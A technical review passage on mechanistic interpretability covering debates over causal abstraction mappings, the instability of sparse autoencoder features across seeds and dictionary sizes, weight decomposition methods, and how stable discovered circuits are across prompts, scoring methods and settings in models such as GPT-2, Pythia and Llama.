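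Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence too weak to need an explanation, because patching along the MLP direction changed which name the model preferred only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same behaviour, so one can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. Wu and colleagues are right that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial if the difference was tiny to begin with. Here, however, the right name started about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference would reduce that to about 6 times.

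The two groups disagree more about what to call the result than about GPT-2 itself. Neither thinks that the MLP layer normally carries the position of the name, and Wu and colleagues found a direction in the running list at about the same depth, with an IIA of about 70%. Wu and colleagues make a more damaging criticism of Makelov and colleagues' experiments on factual recall, which fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might only show that patching can copy an answer from one sentence to another.

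### Limits on the mapping

The simplest reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. One reason for this limit is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums of activations, so they can easily use information that a weighted sum can recover. The results on Pythia also support it, because a linear map could not make a random model appear to follow the algorithm. But networks don't have to store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that mark a symbol's position by the size of its representation instead of its direction. They know of no large pretrained language model in which researchers have shown a non-linear representation of a causal variable, but that could partly be because most researchers look only for linear ones.

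Another reply requires the mapping to work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements any algorithm that some mapping can recover, since even a contrived mapping tells a researcher how to control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. Suppose a child is shown two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the pairs agree, meaning that both match or neither does. If she does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage with arrows, once she can tell up from down. An algorithm that fits only the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. The map that failed on new names has the same limitation.

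Investigators choose which new inputs to try, and a mapping might work on new names but fail on new sentence structures. Whether it works on the chosen inputs depends on the network. The requirement that a mapping work on new inputs therefore reflects the investigators' purposes less than it might seem to, provided they choose the inputs before they see the results.

Researchers could also count the map's complexity against an explanation. The explanation's description length would then include the map as well as the algorithm, so a short algorithm would lose its advantage if its map worked like a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity and never agreed how to settle it. Geiger and colleagues favour compact algorithms because such algorithms tend to generalise, but they set no explicit penalty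 for a complicated map. They expect the right limits to differ between kinds of system and task.

Any complexity penalty requires a way to measure complexity and a decision about how much it counts against accuracy, and neither can be read from the network's weights. A fixed measure can still reveal something about the network. In the largest Pythia model, maps with only one or two layers reached perfect alignment only as training progressed. The researchers chose the size of the maps, but the improvement came from changes in the model.

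## Whether features belong to the network or to the method that finds them

Sutter and colleagues could align an algorithm with random networks because their maps could be so complicated. Sparse autoencoders use a simpler kind of description. They are trained to represent each activation as a sum of a few directions from a fixed set. They became a central tool for finding features after researchers gave up on single neurons, too many of which respond to several unrelated things. But if the directions are features of the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them too.

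### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, whose weights stay fixed. It learns a dictionary of directions. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list *f* of coefficients, one for each dictionary entry:

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

The decoder multiplies each entry by its coefficient and adds up the results:

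*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

*E* and *D* are matrices of weights, *b* and *c* are lists of constants, and the columns of *D* are the dictionary entries. In the simplest version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the coefficients to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every entry has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the entries longer and the coefficients smaller. A newer type of SAE, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest coefficients for each input.

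Two dictionaries can do equally well on the same activations. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and only (5, 0) and (4, 3) occur. The table gives the coefficients for two dictionaries.

| Activation | Entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Entries (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 and 0 | 4 and 3 |
| (4, 3) | 4 and 3 | 5 and 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly, and the coefficients add up to 12 in each column, so the loss is the same. But under the first dictionary, (5, 0) is a single feature and (4, 3) is a mixture of two, while under the second the reverse is true.

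In this case a third dictionary, with entries (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), has a lower sparsity penalty than either of the other two. It represents each activation with only one entry, and the coefficients add up to 10. The sparsity penalty can therefore determine which dictionary is chosen when activations lie along a few separate directions.

### The hope for one complete list

Some researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder (SAE) would find a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). With such a set, people might be able to verify that a model will never lie, by checking that none of its features produces lying. The set would also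 be the clearest example of a determinate fact about a network above the level of its arithmetic.

### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether SAE features are unique by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and varying only their random starting weights.

To compare two dictionaries, they paired the entries one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. An entry counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46°, well below the angle between random directions in hundreds of dimensions,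 which is almost always close to 90°.

Two SAE dictionaries with 131,000 entries each, trained from different random seeds on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their entries. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for Pythia-160M shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds and seemed to be levelling off above zero.

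Many unshared entries made sense to people. For example, one dictionary had an entry for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the other had nothing similar. The entry's description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. On average, though, entries that appeared in more dictionaries had better descriptions.

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed with each other considerably more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap. Larger dictionaries and more active entries reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

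Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses. They attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can stop. This explanation counts against the method more than against the idea that features belong to the network, since a network could still have one best dictionary that training rarely finds.

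### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues tested whether smaller dictionaries are complete by inserting entries from larger ones, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the new entry adds information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the new entry overlaps with existing ones, and the SAE's reconstruction now includes the same information twice.

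"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports results from eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. The 1,536-entry dictionary had 657 entries with no close match in the smallest one, including an entry for the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary usually reduced its reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. The error was still falling at 98,304 entries, though this doesn't prove that every dictionary is incomplete.

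Larger dictionaries also contained entries that looked like combinations of smaller ones. To see why, suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine entries, one for each combination, only one has to be active. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and both have a coefficient of 1, the penalty for a blue square is 2. A single "blue square" entry halfway between them needs a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. The combined entry therefore gives a lower penalty even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

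Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the entries of a 49,152-entry dictionary, treating each entry as an activation. This "meta-SAE" broke an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. A language model given only the descriptions of an entry's parts picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time.

This is good evidence that many entries have interpretable parts, but weaker evidence that the parts are more basic. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among the entries, so the Einstein entry may contain much that its parts don't. The meta-SAE also favours sparse descriptions, as the first SAE does. Whether "blue square" is a unit for the network depends on what later layers do with it, and neither technique tests that. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

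### Features that recur and features that don't

Comparing two dictionaries can't show whether an entry turns up in half of all runs or never again. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each of the 16,384 entries in a dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called an entry stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About 52% of the entries were stable and 10% were unstable.

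Removing stable entries made GPT-2 much worse at predicting the next token than removing unstable ones did. The researchers removed entries by setting their coefficients to zero and putting the resulting reconstruction back into the model. They removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, because unstable entries are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). The removals also had very different effects on the reconstruction error, but this is less surprising, since training should find the directions that reduce the error most in nearly every run.

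Unstable entries often responded to fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable entries more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "no longer" and similar expressions.

These findings make the 30% figure for Llama less damaging. The other 70% of entries were not necessarily arbitrary, because an entry that recurs in half of all runs would often fail to match in a single comparison. The model also seems to depend least on the entries that are least likely to recur. But Gerasimov and colleagues didn't study that Llama dictionary, and their test left out the 38% of GPT-2 entries between the two extremes. Their results also varied between models. At most about 4% of entries were unstable in Gemma 2 2B, but the share reached 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M with a dictionary of 65,536 entries.

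When the procedure was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control, few entries were stable. Recurrence therefore distinguished a trained network from a random one, which automated interpretability scores had failed to do.

### A shared plane with different axes

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable entries occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that they are not just noise. A simple classifier trained to pick out the unstable entries in one dictionary worked about as well on another. The main directions among one run's unstable entries also approximated those of other runs well.

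Two SAEs can have different entries for the same region. Suppose a model represents the last digit of a number by ten points spaced evenly around a circle, roughly as Kantamneni and Tegmark found. Digit 0 is at 0°, digit 1 is at 36°, and digit 5 is at 180°. One SAE has three entries for the plane of this circle, at 0°, 120° and 240°. A second SAE's entries are rotated by 60°, to 60°, 180° and 300°.

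Either SAE can reconstruct all ten points exactly. If the circle has a radius of 1, digit 0 is the point (1, 0), and the two reconstructions are:

first SAE: 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0)

second SAE: 1 × (0.5, 0.87) + 1 × (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0)

For digit 5, the second SAE uses one entry and the first uses two. Over all ten digits, the coefficients add up to the same total for both SAEs. But every entry in one dictionary is 60° from the nearest entry in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the 0.7 rule the two dictionaries share no entries.

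A researcher with the first dictionary might report a feature for numbers ending in 0, and a researcher with the second might report one for numbers ending in 5. The activations give no reason to prefer either set of axes. But the plane and the positions of the digits in it are determinate, since both researchers could recover them from their own dictionaries.

The tie depends on how the activations are spread out and on the size of the dictionary. If only the points at 0°, 120° and 240° occurred, the first SAE would have the lower penalty. With ten entries for this plane, an SAE would have a lower penalty if it gave each digit its own.

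Gerasimov and colleagues tested the same idea on artificial activations, which they made by combining directions from a list of 100. Of these, 80 pointed anywhere in a 32-dimensional space and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the entries they learned for the other 20 recurred across runs only about 25% of the time.

This experiment supports the explanation, but it also shows that SAEs can miss directions that are determinate. The researchers had put the 20 directions in the data themselves, and the SAEs failed to find them. Using what they knew about how they had made the data, the researchers could even recover some of the directions from the SAE's errors. An unstable entry may therefore mean that a plane has no preferred axes, or that it has some and the SAE missed them. For GPT-2, nobody knows which is more common.

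The region in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable entries fill the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Any two regions that large overlap substantially, so some of the agreement between runs is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that a choice of axes explains every unstable entry.

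### Whether better dictionaries would agree

One reply to these results is that SAEs are a young method and better ones will converge. More training alone doesn't seem to be enough. In GPT-2, the share of unstable entries fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. With the L1 penalty, less than 1% of entries were unstable, but the reconstruction accounted for only 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with similar sparsity. A more promising approach was to build a new dictionary from the entries that recurred most across several runs. After brief training, this dictionary was nearly as accurate as an ordinary one and much more stable.

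Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee correctness, though. If a rule always placed the first entry at digit 0 on the circle of digits, every run would agree, but the choice of digit 0 would still be arbitrary.

Agreement can also come from the data. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary SAEs, trained to reconstruct activations, with "end-to-end" SAEs, trained to preserve GPT-2's outputs. The end-to-end SAE needed about 28 active entries per token to do as well as an ordinary SAE with 69. But when trained from different seeds, the ordinary SAEs learned similar entries, while the end-to-end ones learned quite different entries. Braun and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs capture patterns in the dataset that matter little to the network's computation. If so, stable entries might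 partly reflect the dataset. The results of removing stable entries from GPT-2 suggest this can't be the whole explanation.

Another reply is that a dictionary only has to be useful. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits their task. This advice is sensible for someone who wants to steer a model, because an entry that changes the model's behaviour does so whichever seed produced it. But it doesn't help with claims about what a model lacks. If a dictionary has no entry for deception, a larger one or one trained from another seed might have one, so the missing entry is poor evidence that the model is honest.

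### Describing curved surfaces

The problem may instead be the assumption that features are separate straight directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that networks represent many concepts as manifolds, which are curved surfaces with few dimensions. The circle of digits is a simple example. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found smooth shapes for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. When they gradually moved an activation from the average position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the model uses these positions.

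An SAE can represent such a surface with a small group of entries that are active together everywhere on it, or with entries that each respond to one patch and together cover it like tiles. Bhalla and colleagues found an untidy mixture of the two. Many different tilings can cover the same surface equally well, which would explain why entries change with the seed. This account would also explain why steering with one entry often works badly, since a single entry pushes the activation off the surface.

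In tests on artificial data, the SAE represented the same surface quite differently depending on how many entries it could use at once. A compact group of entries captured the surface best when about four were active. When more were active, the SAE spread the surface over many redundant entries. The researchers could still recover the surfaces by looking for entries that tend to occur together or to exclude one another.

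Surfaces are more likely than single dictionary entries to belong to the network, because two dictionaries can differ in every entry and still describe the same surface. The evidence from Llama is limited, though, because the researchers used sentence templates that varied one concept at a time, which makes a smooth shape easier to find. They also call their use of the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

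### Decomposing the weights

Other researchers have stopped dividing up activations and divide up the weights instead. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the reasoning: if training writes mechanisms into the weights, that is a natural place to look for them. In this approach, researchers write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains that each piece reads how much of the input lies along *v* and writes a matching amount along *u*.

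This sum alone doesn't solve the problem of axes. For example, the matrix that leaves every two-dimensional activation unchanged equals such a sum for any pair of perpendicular directions, so choosing one pair takes further requirements. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) requires that each input need as few pieces as possible and that removing any combination of the other pieces leave the output unchanged. During training, its method searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

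They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Encouragingly, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even when they allowed eight times as many. By contrast, transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate an MLP layer, used more entries whenever their dictionary was larger.

The pieces did less well on other tests. One test searched for a combination of pieces whose removal would harm the model's predictions. After 20 steps of this search, the predictions had changed moderately, but after 160 steps they bore little relation to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable. The pieces also varied with the random seed. Between two runs, the average similarity of the closest directions was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way.

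Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give this. Networks may be easy to train because many settings of their weights work well, and they think a network might likewise have a range of equally faithful decompositions. In that case, runs could keep disagreeing even if the method worked perfectly, and researchers would need to find what all the decompositions have in common.

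## Whether a circuit stays the same across prompts and under intervention

Researchers search for a circuit using a sample of prompts, and a different sample may lead them to a circuit with different connections. If GPT-2 small has one circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), they should find roughly the same one whether the people in the sentences go to a shop or have a long argument. They should also be able to confirm what each part does by removing it, but removing one part can change what the others do.

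### How researchers estimate a circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit largely by hand. Researchers now often use programs that score every connection, or edge, between a network's components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

The program needs pairs of prompts that differ in a crucial word. One prompt might be "Then, Lisa and Sara went to the garden. Lisa gave a drink to", and the altered version would have an unrelated name in place of the second "Lisa". The score of an edge *e* on a prompt *x* is

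*s*ₑ(*x*) = *M*(model run on *x*) − *M*(model run on *x*, with *e* carrying its value from the altered prompt)

where *M* again measures the output, for example by the logit difference.

This score describes a single prompt. To describe the behaviour in general, researchers want the population mean *μ*ₑ, which is the average score over every prompt of that kind. They estimate it from a sample of *n* prompts:

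*μ*ₑ ≈ (*s*ₑ(*x*₁) + *s*ₑ(*x*₂) + … + *s*ₑ(*x*ₙ)) / *n*

To get the circuit, they then keep the edges whose averages are furthest from zero, up to a chosen number or above a threshold, and drop any that lead nowhere.

Testing every edge separately is slow, so most programs approximate the scores. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of *M* (how strongly the output responds to a very small change in that activation). A popular version, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the original prompt and the altered one.

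Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit found this way is a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and that researchers should report how much it varies. In GPT-2 small, the exact score of an edge varied from prompt to prompt, and the approximate scores varied even more relative to their means.

Suppose an edge's scores have a standard deviation of half their mean. An average over 100 prompts would then typically be within about 5% of the true value. This is precise enough to separate an important edge from an irrelevant one, but not to separate two edges with similar averages on either side of the cutoff. If their true averages are 1.00 and 0.98 and the errors are independent, the weaker edge would score higher in nearly 40% of samples. Some edges would therefore be in the circuit for one sample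 of prompts and not for another, even if every edge had a fixed true average.

### Drawing a new sample of prompts

Researchers often measure how similar two circuits are with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 14, they contain 26 different edges in total, so the index is 14/26, or 0.54. Each circuit then contains 70% of the other's edges. This overlap is far above chance, since two random sets of 20 edges from GPT-2 small would share at least one edge only about once in 80 tries.

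Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. They used three tasks, IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. In Greater-Than, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" so that the second year is later than the first. In subject-verb agreement, it has to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

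The study changed the prompts in three ways: bootstrap resampling, generating new prompts, and paraphrasing existing ones. Bootstrap resampling draws a new sample from the existing prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The study didn't paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, so all three methods can be compared for only five of the eight combinations of model and task.

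| Change to the prompts | Average overlap, all combinations tested | Average overlap, the same five combinations | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree, same five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 | 38% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than replacing them with new ones, which is odd. In the ordinary Llama model, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of the IOI prompts under bootstrap resampling, but on only 15% of the newly generated ones. One likely reason is that the experiments started from different prompts. For IOI, the researchers used a ready-made dataset from one earlier study and a sentence generator from another.

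A circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of prompts doesn't explain the model's behaviour, so its instability is weak evidence about the mechanism. GPT-2 small gives a better test because its bootstrap circuits for IOI disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts. Their average overlap was 0.67, at which two circuits of equal size share about 80% of their edges. The overlap for subject-verb agreement was 1.00, but this means little because the circuit had only one edge.

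The overlaps for GPT-2 small fell into separate clusters, which suggests that the search sometimes settles on one of several distinct circuits. Méloux and colleagues relate this pattern to non-identifiability, but instability alone doesn't prove that several circuits are correct, because a noisy search could give different circuits even when only one is correct.

Stability doesn't prove that a circuit is correct either. Another experiment used random noise in the input instead of the usual intervention. With a lot of noise, the circuits became more alike but reproduced the model's behaviour poorly.

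### Changing the settings

The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of prompts. Méloux and colleagues searched for the Greater-Than circuit in the instruction-trained Llama model with seven combinations of settings. They took the most central result, which had 28 edges, as the median circuit. Another search gave a 10-edge circuit that shared only three edges with the median circuit, out of 35 distinct edges across the two, for an overlap of 0.086.

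The two searches differed in how they combined scores across prompts (one took the mean, the other the median) and in the values they used to replace activations. The resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so a researcher would have little reason to choose between them from the data alone.

Other low overlaps are less worrying. Changing only the replacement values gave a 16-edge circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was 0.571, or 16/28, so the median circuit must have contained all 16 of those edges. The two searches ranked the edges similarly but stopped at different points.

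The variation also stayed within a small part of the network. When the researchers varied several settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits, which together used 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. One edge, from the second-to-last MLP to the output, appeared in over 91% of the circuits, but about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%. These results are consistent with a stable core plus edges whose inclusion depends on the method.

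### Better scores

A better approximation can make circuits more stable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identified a flaw in how EAP-IG averages slopes. Suppose an activation moves through the values *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ as the altered prompt gradually turns into the original, and the output's slope at each step is *g*₀, *g*₁, and so on. EAP-IG gives the score

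(*a*ₖ − *a*₀) × (average slope)

Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies each slope by the movement that takes place at that step:

*g*₀(*a*₁ − *a*₀) + *g*₁(*a*₂ − *a*₁) + …

In an example from the proof, an activation rises by ⅓, then by 1, then by ⅓, while the slope is 1, then 0, then 1, so the output changes by ⅓ + 0 + ⅓ = ⅔. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise, 5/3, by the average slope, ⅔, and gets 10/9. It would therefore rank this edge above one with a constant slope that changes the output by 1, even though that edge has the larger effect.

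For each task, Wu and colleagues tested the two methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000. In four GPT-2 and Pythia models, the circuits that CEAP found in different samples overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, but CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful. The greater overlap supports the view that some of the earlier variation came from the scoring method rather than from the network.

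### Different circuits for different sentences

Wu and colleagues found that wording still mattered with the better scores. They took 1,000 prompts written in different templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt. A circuit's unfaithfulness was

*U* = |1 − (effect of the crucial word in the circuit) / (its effect in the full model)|

The researchers generally chose a circuit size at which average unfaithfulness was below 0.2. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. They also found differences between templates on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

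But these templates differ in more than wording. In "The teacher from the parents", the noun that determines the verb comes early, so the network has to carry the noun's grammatical number (singular) to the end of the prompt. In "The teachers that the parent", that noun is the last word, so its number is already where the network needs it. This difference may explain the two groups.

Wu and colleagues also ran the circuit from one prompt on another. The first prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent", the beginning of a phrase like "The teachers the parent knows". Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges but shared only 164, or 12.6% of the distinct edges in the two. On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the incorrect form, and the prompt's own circuit gave it a probability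 0.07 higher. With the first prompt's circuit, the incorrect form's probability was 0.22 higher.

Wu and colleagues take this as an example of a circuit that acts in the opposite direction from the one intended, but their test shows only that the circuit doesn't transfer. In the test, everything outside the circuit keeps its value from the altered prompt, "The teachers the parents", which requires the other verb form, so the wrong form would also come out ahead if the circuit had no effect on this sentence.

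Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone could find a circuit that covers every template for a task, because the number of templates is practically unlimited. They add that people can solve such a task with one algorithm, so a model that uses several has compressed its data poorly. Their argument depends on how many circuits new templates require. Their 30 subject-verb templates formed two main groups. A complete account would need only a few circuits if further templates also fell into these groups, but if each new kind of sentence needed another circuit, the account would keep growing, as the statistical view predicts.

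They also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, which would make every task circuit stable by definition. Researchers would then have to find out how many such tasks there are and whether they can predict which one a new prompt belongs to.

Some of the variation between individual prompts comes from the measure itself. One prompt had an unfaithfulness of 20, although most prompts in its template had low values. If the crucial word changes the full model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's output by 0.21, the difference is only 0.2, but dividing it by 0.01 gives an unfaithfulness of 20. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values usually came from prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero, so these values don't show that the circuit failed badly.

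### Why paraphrasing seemed to matter so little

Wu and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues as having shown that paraphrased prompts can give dramatically different circuits. That is hard to reconcile with the average overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrasing, the highest of the three averages in their study. This high average also seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' own finding that some templates have almost no edges in common.

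The two studies used different kinds of rewording. Méloux and colleagues compared whole datasets before and after paraphrasing, and paraphrased only the IOI and Greater-Than prompts. The other study found near-zero overlap on subject-verb agreement, where the templates change a sentence's grammar as well as its wording.

Averaging can also hide differences between prompts. Suppose one edge scores 1 on prompts with template A and 0 on prompts with template B, while another edge does the reverse. In any dataset with equal numbers of prompts from each template, both edges average 0.5. Researchers would find both edges in every such dataset, so the circuit would look stable even though no prompt uses both. Wu and colleagues avoided this by finding a circuit for each prompt.

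Circuit size may also matter. Most of the circuits Méloux and colleagues found had a few dozen edges or fewer, because their search began with the 30 highest-scoring edges and stopped once it had a path from input to output. Wu and colleagues' circuits often had hundreds of edges, and their circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small had 6,000. If the strongest edges are shared across many wordings and the weaker ones vary, small circuits would overlap more than large ones. Comparing small and large circuits on the same prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from size.

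### The same components with different signals

A model can use the same attention heads on two prompts but send different information between those heads. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a method that finds a circuit from one run of the model, without patching. The method identifies the components that cause a head to attend where it does and the signals they send to it. Each signal is a small part of an activation, and the researchers could describe many of the signals in a few words.

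On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Franco and colleagues found that the circuits for individual prompts formed distinct clusters. The attention heads received systematically different signals in each cluster, which the researchers interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. The model thus seems to have several procedures, each covering many prompts. Franco and colleagues didn't use edge attribution patching, so their results also make it less likely that the circuit differences between prompt templates are just a product of that method.

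They tested IOI in four languages and found a similar pattern. The models reused components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. Circuits for more closely related languages tended to be more alike. Whether two languages use "the same" circuit therefore depends partly on whether one compares the components or the signals.

Earlier evidence for stability mostly concerned components. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that different circuits reuse the same parts, such as the induction heads found both in the IOI circuit and in circuits for continuing repeated text. In 2024, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick compared IOI with a task in which GPT-2 medium had to give the colour of one object from a list. About 78% of the heads in the two circuits were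 the same. Adjusting four heads to behave more as they do in IOI raised accuracy on the colour task from about 50% to 94%. This is good evidence that the shared heads do a similar job in both tasks, because the researchers used what they knew about one circuit to improve the other.

In 2024, Jatin Nainani and colleagues tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small on sentences that repeat both names, the kind that Wang and colleagues had used to try to confuse the model. They found that the circuit kept all its original components and only gained some input connections. The two circuits are therefore identical if we compare their components, but not if we compare their edges. For example, if a circuit keeps all 20 of its edges and gains 10, the overlap is 20/30, or 0.67.

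These findings are compatible with the differences between templates. A model could have a limited set of heads with fairly general functions, such as copying a name, and combine them differently for different sentences. The heads would then be more stable than any one circuit that connects them.

### Circuits with a guarantee

Researchers can also leave out the parts of a circuit that depend on the sample. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run an existing search method 1,000 times, deleting a random selection of the examples each time, and count how often each component or edge appears. With a 95% cutoff, they include an edge if it appears in more than 95% of the runs and exclude it if it is absent from more than 95%. They make no decision about the remaining edges, which also stay out of the final circuit.

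The guarantee covers a limited number of changes to the dataset. If *p* is the chance of deleting each example and *τ* is the cutoff, that number is

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down.

If someone changes *r* examples, a run deletes all of them with probability *p*ʳ, and the change then has no effect on that run. The vote for an edge can therefore fall by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. Anani and colleagues used *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95 for image classifiers. With these values, changing one image can lower a vote from 95% to 55% at worst, which is still a majority. Changing two could lower it to 31%, so the guarantee covers only one changed image.

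Guarantees that cover more changes require deleting more data. The largest in the study covers 59 changes and would require each run to delete about 99% of the examples. This is possible with a large set of prompts but leaves too little data with a small one.

In GPT-2 small, certified circuits needed far fewer edges than ordinary circuits to reach full accuracy. The share of edges fell from 30% to 13% on IOI and from 4% to 1% on Greater-Than, so many edges that the ordinary search included were unnecessary for these prompts. But on a different set of IOI prompts, the certified circuit needed 49% of the edges to reach its best accuracy. It seems that even a circuit that is stable on one kind of prompt can be too small for another.

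The results for image classifiers are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues take such gains as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. An explanation of the network should also reproduce the network's behaviour, and a circuit that is right where the network is wrong doesn't do that.

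Certified circuits for images generally changed less than ordinary ones when researchers repeated the search on a different set of photographs. The formal guarantee covers changes to only a few examples, so it doesn't extend to a new set of photographs or to rewriting every prompt in a new template. Certification also doesn't remove the problem with averaging. If the dataset always contains enough prompts from templates A and B, edges for both can pass the vote even if no single prompt uses both sets.

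### Networks trained to have small circuits

Unstable circuits might result from how researchers normally train networks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each component can affect only a few others. On simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text about equally well. Removing a circuit but keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

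*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But it notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

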